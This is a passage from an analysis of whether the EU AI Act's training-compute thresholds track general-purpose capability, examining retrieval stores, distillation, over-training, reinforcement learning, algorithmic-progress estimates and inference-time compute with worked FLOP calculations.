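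Lyu and colleagues suspected that researchers had underestimated retrieval because they used poor stores, often just Wikipedia. They tested their own, more varied store on two of Meta's later Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU, AGI Eval uses admissions tests such as the SAT, MATH contains competition problems, and GPQA asks graduate-level science questions. The averages also cover MMLU and the rest of GPQA.

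| Test | 8B alone | 8B with store | 70B alone | 70B with store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| AGI Eval | 56.2 | 58.9 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| GPQA, chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 |
| Average of all tests | 48.3 | 55.1 | 68.8 | 71.2 |

On average, the store closed a third of the gap between the small model and the large one. It closed nearly three quarters of the gap on MMLU Pro but only about an eighth in GPQA chemistry. The larger model did worse with the store in all three GPQA subjects. (The 70B model was also a newer release, so size isn't the only difference between the two.)

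Better search could close more of the gap. When Lyu and colleagues used the correct answers to pick the three most helpful passages out of 100, the small model averaged 71.2% on the multiple-choice exams other than GPQA, compared with 70.1% for the large model alone. This result is an upper limit, because no real system has the answers in advance and the method may favour passages that lead the model to the right option by luck. Real systems may still achieve part of the gain. *ReasonIR* (2025) reports that retrieval with an encoder trained specifically for reasoning questions added 3.9 points on MMLU and 7.1 on GPQA for models with seven or eight billion parameters.

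A store may not need to be enormous either. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to three billion parameters and gave them stores of different sizes. A store of one token per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain they saw. Shao and colleagues, by contrast, saw scores keep rising as their store grew to 1.4 trillion tokens. The two findings are hard to compare because Singh and colleagues' stores held at most 20 billion tokens, about a seventieth of MassiveDS, and came from general web text.

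### Small models that search the web

By 2026, developers were training small models to run their own searches, read the results and search again. *LiteResearcher* (2026) describes a model with four billion parameters that scored 71.3% on the text questions in GAIA, which take several steps of research. WebSailor, an older search model with 30 billion parameters, scored 53.2% on GAIA. The smaller model also scored 83.1% on Frames, which requires combining facts from several documents.

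The small model did much worse on harder tests, scoring 22.0% on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam and 27.5% on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find. A BrowseComp question can require reading more than 20 pages, often more text than the model can take in at once.

*Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) reports similar results for a general model with three billion parameters. With search tools, the model scored 69.9% on GAIA, level with many larger systems. It also did far better than the developer's previous model of the same size, so much of the improvement must have come from training rather than web access. Both models were evaluated on many tests, but most of these measure one broad activity, finding and combining information.

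In some specialised fields, small models gain more from retrieval than the best large ones because they have more gaps in their knowledge. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about nuclear fusion. Access to research papers raised the score of Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, from 34.7 to 48.5 and reduced its serious physics errors. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 gained far less. Gemma 4 still finished behind the top four models.

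Small models also differ greatly in how well they use the same store of information, and their parameter counts are a poor guide to the difference. *LMMR* (2026) compares eight models with 0.8 billion to four billion parameters, all using the same search method on 7,405 questions that require combining facts. Scores ranged from 40.5 to 71.8 on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words. The lowest-scoring model had three billion parameters, and the smallest model beat it by almost nine points.

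### When retrieval makes answers worse

Some small models do worse when they have passages to read. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) first tested each model without passages. Pandey then gave a seven-billion-parameter model passages containing the answers. It correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had previously got wrong, and it got 41.6% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong.

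In most of the failures, the model's reply had little to do with the passage. The seven-billion-parameter model refused to answer or hedged in about a quarter of its failures, although the answer was in the text. Telling a smaller model that it could ignore unhelpful passages made almost no difference.

With retrieval, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 improved on Lyu and colleagues' exams, but in Pandey's test its score on Natural Questions fell from 24.0% to 17.5%. Differences between the collections of text being searched probably explain much of this. Pandey's covered about 2% of Wikipedia, and for roughly five questions in six, the best of the basic search methods found no passage containing the answer among its top five results, so the model was usually reading irrelevant text.

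That doesn't explain the failures when the answer was in the passage, but those figures may be too pessimistic for other reasons. Pandey chose passages that contained the words of the answer, and some may have mentioned the right name or year without answering the question. The scoring also required an exact match, and accepting wordier and partly matching answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. The models were older and had been compressed to run on cheap hardware. The experiment is good evidence that attaching a store doesn't automatically improve a small model, but it doesn't show that small models in general can't use one.

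### A store supplies knowledge more readily than skill

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether she may sublet her flat and wants a reply of under 100 words. A document store can supply the housing law and the text of a standard lease, but the model still has to identify the clause that applies, find the exception for short lets and keep to the word limit. Reasoning and following instructions depend mainly on the model, even when the store supplies the knowledge.

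Most of the evidence fits this division. Retrieval helped most with trivia and least with conversation, summaries and the hardest science questions. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) finds that small models with good retrieval can approach larger systems when answering from cited papers, but that a model's own capacity still matters for complex reasoning. Singh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their experiments, retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most in the smaller models. But on most of the multiple-choice tests, it improved accuracy most in the larger models, which were better at ranking the right answer above the wrong ones.

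But retrieval can also make up for some weakness in reasoning, as long as someone has written down how to solve a similar problem. The eight-billion-parameter Llama gained nine points on MATH, whose competition problems test more than recall of facts. A textbook passage can contain a method as well as a fact, and a model that would not have thought of the method may still be able to follow it.

For a law about generality, the relevant distinction is between domains and tasks. Retrieval clearly expands the range of subjects a model can answer questions about. It's much less clear that retrieval expands the kinds of task a model can do, since a speech transcription model with access to Wikipedia would still only transcribe speech.

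Retrieval can still affect whether a model meets the AI Act's definition, because the Act requires a model to perform its tasks "competently". A small chatbot may explain tax forms, medicines and building rules clearly but make many mistakes. If it can consult the forms and the rules, some of its explanations may become accurate enough to count as competent. Retrieval is therefore more likely to help a small, versatile model meet the definition than to turn a narrow model into a general one.

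### What a store adds to the legal totals

A store consists of text and vectors, so it adds nothing to the language model's parameter count. The encoder has its own parameters, but usually not many. The one Shao and colleagues used had 177 million.

Building the index does take computation. The encoder processes each token once, using about two FLOP per parameter, compared with six for training, and it is usually much smaller than the language model. Shao and colleagues report that OLMo 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, was trained on two trillion tokens, while MassiveDS contains 1.4 trillion.

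- Training OLMo: 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP
- Indexing MassiveDS: 2 × (177 × 10^6) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP
- Training OLMo on the text of MassiveDS instead: 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP

OLMo is below the 10^23 FLOP threshold with or without the store. Even if a regulator counts all the indexing, the total is about 8.45 × 10^22 FLOP. If the developer had also trained OLMo on the text in the store, the total would have been about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Training on the text takes more than 100 times as much computation as indexing it.

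Indexing probably doesn't count toward the threshold anyway. The European Commission counts only training computation that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters, and indexing text for a finished model updates none of them. Atlas is a harder case because Izacard and colleagues rebuilt its index repeatedly during training as the encoder changed, and a regulator could argue that this work contributed to the updates. For a model like OLMo, counting indexing would add only about 0.6% to the total, so changing the rule would not make the threshold reflect what the store contributes.

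OLMo may well be a general-purpose model even without a datastore, since it has seven billion parameters and recital 98 mentions one billion. But the compute figure is practically the same whether the model relies only on its training or can also retrieve from 1.4 trillion tokens of text.

The store can also change after the model's release. Izacard and colleagues tested Atlas on facts that had changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which football club Theo Walcott played for. With a 2017 copy of Wikipedia as its store, Atlas gave the correct 2017 answer 57.7% of the time. When they replaced the store with a 2020 copy, without further training, Atlas gave the correct 2020 answer 53.1% of the time. A language model of the same size without a store answered correctly 12.1% of the time for 2017 and 2.9% for 2020.

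A company can add retrieval to a model without the provider's help. Shao and colleagues note that simple retrieval works even with models that outsiders can only send text to, because the retrieved passages are added to the input. A hospital could add medical guidelines this way, or a law firm could add case law, and the provider might never know.

Neither customer would become the provider of a modified model under the Commission's one-third rule, because attaching a store involves no training. Even building retrieval into the network requires little additional training. Borgeaud and colleagues added RETRO's retrieval layers to already trained models using only 3% as many sequences as the original training. The resulting models soon outperformed the originals and performed nearly as well as versions of RETRO trained from scratch.

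## Training methods that get more from smaller models

Using training compute to identify general-purpose models also assumes that a given breadth of ability takes roughly the same amount of compute over time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a counterexample. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with about as much compute as GPT-3, but the newer model does substantially better on the 57 MMLU exams. Between the two models, developers had learned to choose better data, train small models for longer, copy from larger models and reward correct answers.

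The assumption fails for exam scores. It is less clear whether it also fails for breadth of ability, because much of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where small models have improved the most.

### Hooker's comparisons from 2024

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, July 2024) argued that the relationship between compute and performance was changing too fast for a fixed threshold. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, an older model with 180 billion. Aya 23, also with 8 billion, beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years.

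These comparisons are about parameters, and they look less dramatic when measured in compute. Falcon's developer reported 3.5 trillion training tokens and Meta reported about 15 trillion for Llama 3:

- Falcon: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP
- Llama 3: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Llama 3 had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth as much training compute, which was still well above the Commission's later threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations. The leaderboard used public tests, so some of the rise in scores may come from developers tuning their models to those tests.

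Hooker was writing about the EU and US thresholds for the riskiest models, not about generality. She led the research arm of Cohere, the company behind Aya. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes the same case to policymakers. The methods she listed have become standard, though her examples are now old.

### Selected and synthetic training data

Training takes six FLOP per parameter for every token, even when the token comes from duplicate or low-quality text. Developers can therefore save compute by removing such text. Some train a classifier, a small model that predicts which pages will improve the larger model's results. Others have a strong model write synthetic data, such as explanations and exercises on topics that the web covers badly.

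Microsoft's phi models are the best-known products of this approach. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (Abdin et al., 2024) describes phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that Microsoft trained on 3.3 trillion tokens of heavily filtered web text and synthetic data.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 43.9% |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 67.6% |
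| phi-3-mini | 2024 | 7.5 × 10^22 | 69% |

Phi-3-mini did about as well as Chinchilla across 57 subjects with about an eighth of the compute. The comparison slightly favors Phi-3-mini, because Microsoft had also refined it after pre-training, which DeepMind had not done with Chinchilla. Phi-3-mini has the same parameter and token counts as Model A in the Commission's annex. If they are the same model, the Commission's own list includes a chatbot that performs about as well as Chinchilla but falls below the 10^23 threshold.

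Researchers disagree about how much of these gains comes from data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite a large comparison of training sets in which researchers claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for their best dataset. Most of the older web datasets in that comparison were within a factor of three of each other. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 with improvements in model design. On what they call a naive reading of their result, better data accounts for most pre-training progress up to 2024.

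### Training small models for much longer

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter does not account for the cost of running the model after training, so companies with many users often train small models on far more tokens than that.

Model C in the Commission's annex is an extreme example, with 60,000 training tokens per parameter. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted gives a rough idea of what the extra training achieves:

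| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 12 billion | 4.3 × 10^19 | 2.73 |
| 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.18 |
| 33 billion | 660 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.00 |

The first row uses Chinchilla's ratio. The long training run in the second row uses 3,000 times as much compute and reaches a much lower loss. A 33-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute would reach an even lower loss, but it would cost 55 times as much to run. These figures extrapolate far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, so the exact losses may well be wrong.

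Over-training, as developers call this practice, adds to a model's total training FLOP, so it can push a small model past a compute threshold. Nanbeige4.1-3B, the small 2026 model that did well with search tools, is an example. Its developer reports training the underlying three-billion-parameter model on 23 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the Commission's threshold.

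Still, the table shows that two models trained with the same compute can differ in quality. Over-training raises the compute used to train a typical small model, whereas the other methods in this section lower the compute needed to reach a given score.

### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The student can train on the teacher's written answers or on the scores the teacher gives to every possible next token. Both provide more information than ordinary web text. For example, the teacher's answer may include a worked solution where the web has only the final answer.

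An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate Google's BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train.

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied the method to reasoning. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes how the company used its large R1 model to help produce about 800,000 examples, many with long worked solutions, and trained several smaller models on them. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters:

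| Test | Distilled 1.5B model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 83.9% | 74.6% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 28.9% | 9.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 33.8% | 49.9% |

The small model beat GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard chatbot, at competition mathematics but did much worse on GPQA, a science test on which random guessing would score 25%. Distillation had transferred much mathematical skill to the small model without making it as broadly capable as GPT-4o.

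The student model also took a fair amount of compute. DeepSeek started from one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had already used about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek also found that a large teacher was hard to replace. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME when trained by reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% when distilled from R1 instead.

### Whether to count the teacher's computation

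Suppose a company trains a three-billion-parameter student on three trillion tokens, using the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, as the teacher. By the 6ND formula, training the student takes 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about half the Commission's threshold. Training the teacher took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Erben and colleagues.

The company could have the teacher generate 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, or four billion tokens in all. Generating text takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so the teacher would use 2 × (405 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP. If the teacher instead scored all three trillion tokens while the student trained, it would use 750 times as much compute.

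| Teacher's computation | FLOP | Student's total if included | Counts toward 10^23? | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing four billion tokens | 3.2 × 10^21 | 5.7 × 10^22 | Probably not | Yes, unless the text is public |
| Scoring three trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Disputable | Yes |
| The teacher's own training | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | No |

The last two columns apply the annex of the European Commission's guidelines. Including the written answers raises the student's total by only 6%, but including the scores multiplies it by 46 and takes it far over the 10^23 threshold. If the teacher's own training also counted, the total would be about 700 times the original figure, and a small student would exceed the threshold for systemic risk.

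There are good reasons to leave the teacher's training out of a student's compute total. A hundred students can learn from one teacher, so adding all of the teacher's training to each student's total would count the same computation a hundred times. Erben and colleagues also point out that nobody can reliably work out how much of a teacher's training contributed to a given improvement in the student. They would count the computation a frozen teacher uses to score tokens for a particular student, but not what it uses to generate text that other developers could reuse.

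In the annex, the European Commission excludes the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because providers may be unable to tell that data from other public text. If our company published its four billion tokens, the computation used to generate them would no longer count toward its cumulative total, even though the student model would be exactly the same.

These exclusions make sense as accounting, but they mean that a student model's official total understates the computation its abilities depended on, because the teacher had to be trained first.

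### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Reinforcement learning lets a model improve through its own attempts. A developer might give the model a problem such as "What is 17 × 24?" and have it write 16 solutions. A program checks which solutions end in 408. Training then makes the steps in the successful solutions more likely and those in the others less likely. The method works best where a program can check the answer easily, as in mathematics and coding.

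DeepSeek reported that this method alone, with no worked solutions to imitate, raised the score of a version of its large model on the AIME problems from 15.6% to 71.0%. According to Erben and colleagues, post-training used about 20% of the compute for R1. They estimate that one stage of Llama 3's post-training, in which the model imitates good answers, used about 1% as much compute as its pre-training.

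Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models also use much more computation when they answer. Epoch AI's list of its research, *AI software progress*, describes the improvement as comparable to the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, on at least some tests. The list also says that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

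If post-training made up 20% of R1's total training compute, it used a quarter as much compute as the training before it. A company that did the same amount of work on somebody else's model would fall below the one-third limit in the EU's guidelines on modified models. It would therefore not become the provider of the resulting model, even though post-training gave R1 one of the largest recent gains in reasoning.

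### How fast the compute requirement falls

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate of the combined effect of these improvements. It analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The 95% interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of roughly 6.3 down to 1.8 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses a range of two to six times a year.

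Anson Ho, who led that work, has since become less confident in it. In his February 2026 article for Epoch AI, he notes that the original model assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. One critic calculated that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold growth a year. Ho's best guess is now about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

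MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure. For each level of capability, it measures how quickly the minimum training compute used to reach that level fell. This "catch-up" progress is the relevant kind for a test of generality, since a new small model only has to match the breadth that larger models already had. But each trend line depends on few models, and the overall figure of 60 is a subjectively weighted average. Ho warns that this method can produce absurd results, such as a rate of 30,000 times a year for one level.

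### Whether the gains depend on scale

All these estimates are harder to apply to small models if better methods help mainly in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without certain improvements and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements, which included replacing an older design called the LSTM with the Transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7, so the improvements overlapped.

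Even after adding generous estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, the researchers found a total gain in training efficiency of less than a factor of 100. Ho and colleagues had found a factor of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

The explanation they propose is that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. In their experiments it needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the budgets of 2023, they get:

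- From the LSTM to early Transformers: 352 times
- From Kaplan's balance of parameters and data to Chinchilla's: 3.7 times
- Everything else: 2.6 times

Multiplied together, these come to about 3,400. The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this as conclusive proof that progress has favoured large training runs, which seems too strong. As Ho points out, the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for the LSTM, so the headline figures depend on extrapolating the curves by several orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues had earlier looked for changes in the slope of the scaling curves and judged them negligible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later attempt to measure progress from test scores, assumes that gains are the same at every scale but acknowledges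 that they may not be.

The Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP is still unreliable even if Gundlach and colleagues are right. Their "small" runs used around 10^16 FLOP, ten million times less. A model near the threshold is large by their standards and would get most of the benefit from better training methods.

Their result makes it risky to project past rates forward. GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so the biggest saving on their list cannot explain why later models beat it. They also show that the measured rate depends on the starting point. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, the efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM but stays at a factor of two against an ordinary Transformer.

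### A fixed threshold and a falling requirement

Suppose a model trained with exactly 10^23 FLOP is just broad enough to be general-purpose. If the estimates apply to breadth, the compute needed to match it two years later would be:

| Estimate | Fall per year | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 times | 1.4 × 10^22 |
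| Ho's 2026 best guess | 10 times | 10^21 |
| MIRI | 60 times | 2.8 × 10^19 |

The last figure is hard to believe, and the range is too wide for a regulator to use in setting a new threshold. But even at the slowest rate, the requirement would fall well below the current threshold within two years.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because they want it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and the leading developers keep using more compute. A threshold for generality, by contrast, should fall as training methods improve, unless people also come to expect more of a competent model. The Commission instead raised its generality threshold between the draft and the final guidelines, because it based the figure on the compute companies typically use to train small models, not on the minimum a broadly competent model needs.

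### Why falling prices are a different measure

By most estimates, the price of using a model at a given level of performance has fallen faster than the training compute needed to reach that level. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. Across six tests, prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score to be matched. The fastest falls were the most recent, so they may not last.

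These are the costs of using a model, and they can fall for reasons unrelated to its training compute, such as cheaper chips or a price war. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that they fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year overall. For open-weight models, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes a factor of about 1.3 a year to hardware and about 3 a year to better methods.

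Price and training compute can move in opposite directions. A developer who over-trains a small model uses more training compute to make each answer cheaper. A 40-fold fall in price therefore doesn't mean that the 10^23 FLOP threshold should also fall 40-fold.

### How broad the improved small models are

Small models often make their largest gains on a single kind of task, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they have become general. Erben and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Researchers then tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on synthetic problems and raised its score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%.

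Solving simple arithmetic word problems does not make the 125-million-parameter model general-purpose. Erben and colleagues add that smaller models seem to reason less flexibly across different fields than larger ones. They cite a single early study suggesting that reasoning improves across a wider range of tests at about 1.6 billion parameters. Some of the models in the Commission's annex are already larger than that.

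Hooker's essay also contains evidence that larger models have broader abilities, though she uses it to show how inefficient current training is. Small models learn common patterns well, and making a model much larger mainly helps it learn rare ones. Languages also share a model's limited capacity, so a model of fixed size that covers several tends to do worse in each than a model trained on that language alone. A small model may therefore be excellent at ordinary English requests but poor at Estonian grammar or obscure case law.

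Phi-3-mini fits this pattern. Abdin and colleagues say it cannot store much factual knowledge, and scores poorly on trivia as a result, and that they mostly restricted it to English. They suggest adding a search engine to supply the missing facts. That would help with trivia but probably less with other languages.

But a model can have these gaps and still competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Phi-3-mini can summarise, explain, write code and answer questions in dozens of subjects, and the AI Act doesn't require it to do so in every language. Models only somewhat larger have fewer gaps. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. The measures included MMLU and LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers to questions of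 their own choosing. It is much harder to prepare a model for those questions than for a set of school mathematics problems.

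## Capability added after training: reasoning time, tools and the line between model and system

Training fixes a model's parameters, but the same parameters can produce much better answers if the model works through a problem in writing, makes many attempts or uses a calculator for arithmetic. These methods mainly improve reasoning, whereas retrieval mainly supplies knowledge. The computation they use when the model answers does not count toward its training compute.

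### How a finished model gets better answers

A language model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token it processes. Suppose someone asks when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 3 hours 35 minutes. A model that answers immediately has only a few tokens' worth of computation to work out "13:15". If it first writes that three hours takes the train to 12:40, it gets more computation with each token and can use the intermediate result. This written working is called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long and useful chains of thought.

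A system can also have the model try a problem many times. If a model solves a hard programming problem once in ten tries, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts works is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. The system still has to find the attempt that works, which it can do for a program by running tests. For an essay question, it might take a vote or have another model rate the answers. A vote picks the wrong answer if the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the question right.

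A model uses tools through the software around it. The model writes a request, such as a line of code, and the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. For example, a model that can't reliably multiply two eight-digit numbers itself can write a program to multiply them.

Several instances of a model can also share a job, with one dividing the work and the others doing or checking the parts. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that, in testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could direct and evaluate such "subagents", including some that ran on other models.

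### What OpenAI's first reasoning models gained

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o on the AIME mathematics competition and the GPQA Diamond science questions, scoring each model on single attempts and on the most common answer from 64 attempts.

| Test | GPT-4o, one attempt | GPT-4o, vote of 64 | o1, one attempt | o1, vote of 64 |
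|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 13.4% | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| GPQA, physics | 59.5% | 68.6% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| GPQA, chemistry | 40.2% | 43.0% | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| GPQA, biology | 61.6% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 68.4% |

o1 had extra training and also wrote longer chains of thought than GPT-4o, so the table can't show how much each contributed to the difference in their scores. The difference between o1's scores with one attempt and with 64 comes only from inference compute. The extra attempts raised its mathematics score by nine points, barely changed its chemistry score and slightly lowered its biology score. When OpenAI generated 1,000 attempts per problem and used a trained scoring function to choose among them, o1 reached 93% on AIME.

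Performance improved even more in programming. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. No human contestant could have made that many attempts, so the higher score is weak evidence of how the model would do under the competition's rules.

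OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, showed a similar pattern on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize tested an early version of o3 with 6 and 1,024 samples per puzzle (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). It reports scores of 76% with 6 samples (*Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*) and 87.5% with 1,024, which used 172 times as much compute.

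Using more computation at inference can greatly improve a system's performance without making it more general. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero chose moves without searching ahead, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With search, the same network had a rating of 5,185, far above any human player, but it could still play only Go.

### Expressing the gains as training compute

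Nine points on a mathematics exam and 150 points in a programming contest are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute *C*.
2. Measure its performance again with the improvement, such as a calculator.
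3. Estimate the training compute *C*′ that a model would need to perform as well without the improvement.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

If a calculator helps a model as much as five times the training compute would, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues applied the method to published results:

| Method | Where it helped | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
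| Toolformer (several tools) | Facts, mathematics, dates | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought | Many tests | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Rating 100 solutions and choosing the best | Mathematics | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Cooperating agents | Programming | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |

Toolformer was a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. Its developers briefly trained it to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. It beat GPT-3 on the three kinds of test in the table, although Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 used over 20 times as much training compute. By that estimate, Toolformer used at most about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the Commission's threshold of 10^23, while GPT-3 is above it.

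That doesn't make Toolformer as general as GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test is less useful overall than five times the training compute, because extra training tends to help with many tasks, while a calculator helps with sums. They also ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single figure. Many of the figures are lower bounds, based on a larger model that the improved one could beat.

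### How far inference can replace training

The analysts behind Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* estimated in 2023 how much extra computation per answer would make up for a given cut in training compute:

| Kind of task | Extra computation per answer | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Reasoning in steps, or tasks that divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
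| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They had seen the largest savings only in programming and formal mathematics. They also excluded tasks that need particular facts or very specific skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. More reasoning time won't teach Estonian to a model that has never learned any.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler rule of thumb. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, treats each tenfold increase in inference compute as worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute:

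effective training compute = training compute × (increase in inference compute)^0.7

Training a model with one billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the Commission's threshold. To perform like a model at the threshold, the model would need a tenfold increase in effective training compute. If effective compute grows as the 0.7 power of the number of tokens used to answer, that would take about 27 times as many tokens (10^(1/0.7)), or 13,500 instead of a normal 500.

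The developer could instead have trained the same model on 17 trillion tokens, which would have taken another 9 × 10^22 FLOP. A 500-token answer from this model takes about 10^12 FLOP, and the longer answer takes 2.7 × 10^13. The extra inference would exceed the saving in training only after about 3.5 billion answers. A company with a popular chatbot could reach that number, but a company with a few thousand customers probably never would. The smaller company would use much less compute overall with the model below the threshold.

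The example relies on a rough rule that researchers derived from other kinds of model, and small models may not follow it. More recent data give a similar exchange rate, at least for larger models. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published test results from models of different sizes. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. That is 14 times as many tokens in exchange for a tenth of the training compute. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.)

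Using more tokens can make up for less training compute only up to a point. In every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off as models used more tokens, although newer models could usually use more before that happened. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. The data came mostly from science, mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers, and many of the training figures were estimates. The data also covered single runs of each test, so they don't show whether scores would level off in the same way over thousands of attempts, as in OpenAI's programming experiment.

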